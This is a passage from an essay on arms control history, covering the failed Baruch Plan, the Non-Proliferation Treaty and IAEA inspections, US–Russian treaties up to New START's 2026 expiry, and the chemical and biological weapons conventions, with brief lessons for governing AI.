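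The scheme relied on two technical assumptions that proved weak. The first was that the Authority could "denature" its fuel by mixing in another isotope that made it unusable for bombs but not for power. The consultants admitted that a determined state might, with great effort, remove the additive. Other scientists soon raised doubts, and on 9 April 1946, less than two weeks after publishing the report, the Department of State announced in a press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) that a group of leading bomb scientists had met to examine denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the reliance on it misguided. The second assumption was that rich uranium ore was scarce enough to control. By the 1950s prospectors had found too much for that, as Summerscales notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received a narrower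 role. Even a signed agreement might therefore have needed reworking within a decade.

The consultants treated the order of the steps as a separate problem, which might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures of information might shorten a capable nation's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. It also stressed that the United States need not stop making bombs when the Authority opened. The order of the steps soon became the main dispute in the negotiations.

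### Two plans, five days apart

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the new commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He returned mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's supervision, and added punishments for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could each veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that no country could use its veto to escape punishment.

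Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a different one.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | A survey of raw materials first, then international control in stages, and disarmament last | A ban on making, holding and using atomic weapons first, and measures to check compliance afterwards |
| Who keeps the bomb meanwhile | The United States, until the controls are working | Nobody: the United States destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty's taking effect |
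| Veto | No veto over the punishment of violators | The Security Council veto covers all atomic matters |
| Punishment | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes violators under its own laws |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Nations keep them, while one UN committee arranges the exchange of information and another oversees compliance |

Each plan made the other side take the first risk. Gromyko's would have had the Americans destroy their bombs before they could find out whether the Soviet Union was building any. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union reveal its uranium deposits while the Americans went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both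 before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have left after the uranium survey having given up very little. Jervis recommends splitting a bargain into small steps as a remedy for distrust, but this works poorly when one side gives up much more than the other in the early steps.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which probably mattered less. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could hardly punish it without threatening war, and a veto would not stop them from doing that. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann made this objection. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital, which left him little room to give way.

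The Soviet position moved somewhat in the autumn. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, who was at the UN in New York. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. The two sides still did not reach agreement. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so it went no further.

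Talks continued without much hope, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from them. Neither country had paused its weapons work. Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, ran at full capacity during the negotiations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. By 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

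### Why the talks failed

The simplest explanation for the failure is that Stalin wanted a bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and most historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his, so the remark counts against both governments. Gromyko was also recalling events in which he had taken part. The cables are better evidence because they date from the time, but they mostly concern the last three months of 1946. Holloway thinks they show careful attention to the Soviet position at the UN, which need not mean that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even wanted one. We also cannot infer from a programme that Stalin accelerated after Hiroshima how he would have answered an offer in 1944, although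 his spies were already reporting on the American project by then.

There is also good evidence of American insincerity. In May 1946 *Time* reported that Washington meant to "wait & see", since officials believed that the bomb restrained Soviet power politics. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's administration had lost hope by the middle of the year and carried on for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. The consultants sincerely believed in their plan and accepted that it would end the American monopoly, but by June they were no longer in charge.

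Secrecy helped to produce that confidence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was secretly buying up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that the Western allies controlled 97 per cent of its output. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought his estimate far too long, but the secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly. The rules also confused the armed forces. In January 1946 one group of war planners assumed it would have 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. If officials had known how soon the monopoly would end, they might have made more concessions to get an agreement.

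Less secrecy might also have led to war. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for a time, wanted the United States to threaten it with war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a more alarming estimate of the Soviet programme, together with better intelligence about its sites, could have made a preventive strike a realistic option. So it is unclear whether less secrecy would have made the world safer.

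Disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran made every concession on atomic energy look more dangerous. So did the news in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic secrets. The United States had also sent most of its army home, and its officials relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. A ban on atomic weapons would therefore have left the Soviet army with the advantage there.

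The hardest obstacle was the trade-off between transparency and security. American officers wanted enough access to rule out a hidden Soviet bomb programme. They also knew so little about Soviet industry that they struggled to choose targets for a possible war. Inspections that reassured Washington would also have revealed targets for its bombers. Baruch's opening survey would have revealed them while the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

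They conclude that the failure was *overdetermined*, meaning it had more causes than it needed, so removing one or two would not have changed the result. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where the Soviet Union accepted a junior position, the two powers had equal forces, or leaders cared far more about the distant dangers of an arms race. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

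Oppenheimer was less willing to excuse his own side. In a 1948 article, which Summerscales quotes, he called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation but also asked why the United States had failed in something so important to its own interests. He thought the country should have dealt with Soviet leaders directly and at the highest level, and that it had preached openness while guarding its secrets. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had proposed an alternative, a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would refrain from developing atomic weapons, and the other two would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb.

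Some evidence supports Oppenheimer's view. Summerscales describes the Soviet government as cautiously interested in the consultants' plan before Baruch altered it, and Stalin did accept the principle of inspection that November. The United States also never tested him by offering to stop making bombs on the day inspections began. But Stimson's covenant had no safeguards, and Molotov proposed inspectors only when the lack of them had become embarrassing. A fairer offer would still have required Stalin to open his country to foreigners before he had a bomb to deter an attack. It might have produced a longer negotiation or a more limited agreement, but it is much less likely to have put the whole industry under an international owner.

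### Lessons for later technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about governing AI and other powerful technologies. Their most hopeful lesson is that proposals that normally look naive can become official policy when a spectacular new danger appears during an international crisis. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted governments to discuss anything so intrusive. However, supporters of such proposals will have different motives and may change their minds quickly. Hard-headed nationalists can be essential allies but are often the first to withdraw their support. Officials near the end of their careers may be more willing to risk backing such proposals, as Stimson was.

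Scientists had real influence. Oppenheimer had to teach his fellow consultants the physics before they could write a plan, and independent scientists predicted more accurately than Groves how long the American monopoly would last. But scientists were unprepared for Baruch's appointment, and politicians found them naive. Public opinion also mattered but was inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90 per cent thought that the country could not keep it for long.

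The remaining lessons are discouraging. Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information and makes mistakes harder to correct. Policymakers improvise, and domestic quarrels distract them. In 1946 American scientists spent more effort on keeping domestic atomic energy under civilian control than on examining the international plan. A workable agreement is hard to design, and negotiators who attempt one may reveal secrets, offend allies or raise hopes they cannot meet.

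Zaidi and Dafoe also list the ways in which AI, as it stood in 2021, differed from atomic energy:

| | Atomic energy, 1943–1951 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavy, though the basic science was widely known | Much less, with knowledge spread across many countries |
| Spread and economic value | A few sites and uncertain economic value | Already in use around the world, with lower barriers to entry |
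| Understanding the danger | Easy to see how a bomb could do harm | Accident risks can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic |
| Preventing accidents | Easier, because bombs and reactors do not adapt | Harder, because AI systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and can control supplies with little harm to industry | Harder on both counts |
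| Military value | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |

Most of these differences make an agreement on AI look harder than one on atomic energy, which failed. Negotiators in 1946 had also seen a world war and the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while a future technology may give no such warning before governments have to act. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other and have more compatible economic systems than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

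Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the outcome. That warning is somewhat in tension with their verdict that failure was overdetermined. The two are consistent only if the shock is as large as Stalin's death, and there is no way to test this. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to put less weight on the failure of the talks and more on how officials formed their beliefs, responded to new information and chose their strategies.

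## Nuclear treaties: the non-proliferation bargain and the US–Russian limits

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for narrower agreements. Most countries eventually joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their civilian plants. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to limit the missiles and bombers they already had. The NPT is still in force, though Iran has kept inspectors out of its most important sites since June 2025. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired on 5 February 2026.

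### An exchange between unequal parties

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa also built six bombs, but dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen if the talks failed, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome is not a simple measure of what the NPT achieved.

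The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. In return it keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology, which the more advanced members agree to share. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for this. Their promise is less precise than the ban on making weapons, so nobody can say exactly when the United States or Russia has broken it. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

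Members without nuclear weapons also gain from each other's promises. If a country would build a bomb only because its neighbour might, it is in a stag hunt, and inspections can reassure it enough to hold back.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report had rejected this kind of arrangement in 1946, on the grounds that inspection alone could not work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why governments nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks like one that enriches it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else.

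West Germany is their main example. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in being inspected, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could confirm that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

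Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work much like auditors. Each plant keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare them with what they find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant begins the year with 500 kg, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the inspectors find 590 kg, they have to work out whether the other 10 kg is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft.

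Power stations are fairly easy to check. Their fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers, which inspectors can count, and seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved one between visits. Plants that handle powder, gas or liquid are much harder to check, because inspectors have to measure the material, and the measurement errors grow with the amount.

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a state would need for one bomb, in time for other governments to act. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect a loss within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for the low-enriched uranium that most reactors use. These periods reflect how long a state would need to turn each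 material into bomb parts.

A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, shows the limits of accounting. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If the annual balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg, a loss must reach about 260 kg (3.3 standard errors) before inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, assuming they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. That is enough plutonium for more than 30 bombs. The agency therefore takes stock more than once a year and relies heavily on cameras, seals and sensors inside the plant. The consultants of 1946 were too pessimistic about inspecting reactors, but their doubts were more justified for plants like this one.

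Another weakness of accounting is that inspectors can only audit material they know about. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its declared research centre and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found that Iraq had built calutrons, the magnetic separators the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. The United States had long since abandoned the method as inefficient and published much of the design.

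In 1997 the IAEA's board responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. States that accept it must also report on their uranium mines, centrifuge-part factories and nuclear research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory, where a few particles may reveal that somebody has enriched uranium nearby. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it.

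### Civilian aid and India's test

The promise to share technology is older than the NPT. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy. The United States and its allies then exported research reactors and trained thousands of foreign scientists, often with weak safeguards or none.

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its first nuclear test in May 1974, which it described as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules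 for nuclear exports.

Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. He argues that the help makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders confidence that their scientists can build one.

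However, a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, and statistical controls for the threats it faces can only partly correct for this. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb. Such programmes attract foreign attention, and a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide help, many of them for research, while Miller studied power programmes. India's case suggests that an uninspected research reactor is much more dangerous than an inspected power station.

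### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites where it might have hidden the resulting waste. When the inspectors asked to visit the sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

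North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

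Inspectors had found evidence of cheating 14 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, so other governments had plenty of time to respond, but they had no acceptable way to do it. An attack might have led to the destruction of Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, and China did not want sanctions severe enough to bring down the regime. Earlier detection would probably not have changed that.

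### Iran and the 2026 review conference

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg and its enrichment level to 3.67 per cent, about the level used in power stations. The deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

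Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Iran was complying with the deal when the United States left it in 2018. Iran then began to enrich uranium well beyond the deal's limit. By June 2025 it had roughly 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the inspectors lost track of the uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has still not said what happened to its highly enriched stock or let anyone into the bombed sites. The only inspections in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran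 declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council again. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives little chance of action this time, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any measure. In 2006 they let the council act. The great powers no longer agree on enforcing the inspection rules, although the rules have not become weaker since then.

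Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", but the agency's director general sees no technical obstacle. In September, President Masoud Pezeshkian offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. In November, however, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States and Iran are now in a "frozen war" of rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

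Iran remains a member of the NPT, but some of its politicians want to leave. A bill to withdraw reached parliament in September, and its supporters argued that membership brought "nothing but losses" (John, 2026, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Another member of parliament said senior officials had decided to stay in, the Egyptian news site Vetogate reported that month. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a bomb. In mid-November a senior lawmaker still called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

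The attacks also weaken part of the case for accepting inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe call the security risk of inspections modest, but they note that the information gathered could help an enemy target the plants themselves, and a government that expects to be bombed will not consider that a modest risk. But Iran's neighbours and enemies now have to guess where its uranium is, which gives them a reason to attack again.

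NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed statement. The draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American delegates insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its plants. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

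Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, draws the milder lesson that review conferences should not concentrate on regional disputes. The 2015 conference deadlocked over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The treaty remains binding without a joint statement, and most delegates in 2026 still supported it. Iran's missing uranium is a much more serious problem than the lack of a statement.

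### Why a missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT succeeded

In January 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze the number and type of their long-range missiles. It wanted inspectors at missile sites and at the sites that launched civilian spacecraft. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks ended without an agreement.

The Americans wanted to inspect the Soviet space programme because they could not tell it apart from the missile programme. Their satellites had already found the main launch sites, but a 1962 intelligence estimate noted that Soviet missiles and spacecraft used the same rockets and launch facilities. A freeze on missiles would have achieved little if the Soviet Union could keep building them as space launchers.

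By the early 1970s, space rockets and military missiles had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger to lift heavier loads, but they still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. The armed forces were putting their missiles in hardened underground silos, which satellites could photograph and count. Another estimate, in 1971, easily distinguished the two. The American negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) stopped demanding inspections, which removed the main obstacle of 1964.

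Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change mattered in addition to better satellites and improved relations. Another plausible explanation is the shift in the missile balance. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved its lead, and Soviet leaders might have rejected the proposal even without the inspections. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up.

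The best evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's view comes from the talks on anti-satellite weapons that the same two governments held in 1978 and 1979. They could not agree on how to tell a weapon from a civilian spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it. The talks stalled while SALT was still producing agreements, so poor relations cannot be the whole explanation. Roughly equal forces probably made both sides want missile limits, and recognisable silos made it possible to check them.

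President Johnson made the first approach to the Soviet Union, writing secretly to Premier Alexei Kosygin in January 1967. Congress and the public were pressing him to build defences against missiles, and more missiles to overcome any Soviet defences. He warned that if he did, the Soviet Union would respond, and both countries would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples".

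### From SALT to New START

The agreements that followed covered more and more of each arsenal:

| Agreement | Main limits on each side | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and a cap on submarine launchers | National technical means | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two sites for defence against missiles, later one | National technical means | United States withdrew in 2002 |
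| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 | National technical means | Never took effect |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspectors and data from missile tests | Expired in 2009 |
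| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspectors and exchanges of data | Expired in 2026 |

SALT I limited launchers because each side could count the other's by satellite. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what they were used to monitor. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile and their totals rose steeply.

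The INF Treaty was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. Richard Perle, an American defence official, had persuaded President Reagan to propose this in 1981. Perkovich thinks hawkish officials sometimes make such offers mainly to win money from Congress for new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted in 1987. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors watch, which the Soviet Union had always resisted.

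New START also capped launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. A crew then opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. This was a practical answer to the trade-off between transparency and security. The parties carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. They also told each other whenever they moved or scrapped a missile.

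The treaty counted a heavy bomber as one warhead even if it could carry more than a dozen, and it did not cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Even so, each side knew far more about the other's deployed forces than it could have learned from satellites.

### How the limits ended

Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, although Russia was complying with it. Russia broke the INF Treaty by deploying a banned cruise missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the INF Treaty as unfairly favouring others. He argues, without excusing the cheating, that parties need to adjust an agreement when the balance of forces changes, or the disadvantaged state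 will look for a way out.

New START was due to end in 2021, but the parties used their only option to extend it, for five more years. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. It said it would still respect the numerical limits, but it stopped providing the data the Americans needed to verify this.

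In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August 2026 that Washington did not take up the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). By August there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's source. In September 2026 the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

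Nothing has replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and that Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

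Including China makes an agreement harder to reach. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have over 5,000. An equal limit would either let China build many more or require the others to give up most of theirs. Trump said that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Xi's statement before the meeting was slightly encouraging, because it left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

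### Treaties, alliances, coercion and cost

It is difficult to say how far the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because several other forces also limited it. About 30 countries have considered or pursued a bomb, and ten have built one. Alliances gave West Germany and Japan protection without bombs of their own. In the 1970s the United States threatened its alliance with South Korea to make Seoul cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Some governments gave up because a bomb was expensive and would have made their neighbours more hostile.

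Some scholars therefore describe the NPT as collusion between the superpowers, which pressed weaker states to join. Others stress the concessions those states won in exchange. The treaty matters on either account, because a great power that wants to punish a country for pursuing a bomb needs evidence and the support of other governments, and inspections and a common rule help it get both. The Security Council's sanctions on Iran after 2006 depended on all of these.

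Countries that never wanted a bomb lose little by joining the NPT, so a simple comparison of members with non-members exaggerates the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how willing each state was to make treaty commitments in general. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though their correction cannot capture everything a government privately intends. The treaty probably restrained some countries, but mostly where allies, sanctions or fear of a neighbour gave them further reasons to comply.

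The fall in the superpowers' warhead numbers is a poor guide to what the treaties achieved, because treaties did not require all of the cuts. The stockpiles have fallen from peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each, not counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had fallen by about a quarter before any treaty required a reduction. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspectors. The end of the Cold War also made many weapons seem unnecessary.

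Arms control sometimes also encouraged spending. American presidents often had to promise new weapons to get the armed forces and the Senate to support a treaty. Senator Stuart Symington complained in 1972 that the government was using SALT to push Congress into "heavy additional arms expenditures".

The treaties' clearest benefit was the kind of information the Americans had lacked in the missile race of the 1950s. Under New START, each side had regular counts of the other's missiles and could check a sample of the warheads on them. Satellites can still be used to count silos and submarines, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Both countries could load hundreds of spare warheads from storage onto existing missiles. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July 2026 that the United States had confirmed it was ready to do so, according to Stanislav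 Mamrov's report for the Russian state outlet Vesti.

If both sides stay near 1,550 deployed warheads over the next few years, cost and deterrence were probably limiting their arsenals more than the treaty was. A rapid rise would mean that the treaty had been holding the numbers down. Without inspectors, each government will have to judge the other's numbers from much poorer evidence, and may add warheads because it assumes the other already has.

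## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few rare materials and the plants that make them, but chemical and biological weapons can be made with ordinary industrial materials and equipment. Phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics, and a steel tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Governments have still banned both kinds of weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not, so comparing them should give some idea of what inspectors achieve, though only a rough one because the weapons also differ.

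### What the Geneva Protocol left open

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Governments responded in 1925 with the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Members could still develop, make and store both. Many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use these weapons first. The protocol also had no procedure for investigating a breach.

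Governments kept their promise under the Geneva Protocol mainly where they feared retaliation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Both countries had joined the protocol, but Ethiopia could not retaliate in kind. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas against Chinese troops and spread plague among Chinese civilians. In Europe, the main powers of the Second World War all had large stocks of gas but kept them in storage. In the 1980s Iraq, another member, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and in March 1988 its gas attack on the town of Halabja killed thousands of Kurds. UN investigators had confirmed the use of gas in the war in 1984, but the Security Council never punished Iraq for it.

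### A ban defined by purpose

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, calling their consequences "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable". His advisers doubted that the weapons added much to nuclear deterrence, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help weaker states more than the United States. Britain had already proposed to ban biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which more armies wanted to keep. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 189 members by May 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

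The convention's members promise never to develop, make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains it as a ban on everything relevant unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Because the convention has no list of forbidden agents, the ban also covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered or built, such as the mirror-image bacteria that some biologists now fear.

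The same flask of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intends. The American consultants of 1946 thought inspectors of atomic plants could not do this. Auditing is not much help either. An inspector can look for missing kilograms of plutonium because plutonium does not multiply, but a few drops of bacteria can fill a large fermenter within days, so a state could destroy its whole stock before a visit and grow another afterwards.

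The convention got no inspectors, partly because of these difficulties and partly because the Soviet Union refused to admit any. The United States had decided to give up the weapons anyway and thought it would lose little if others cheated. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

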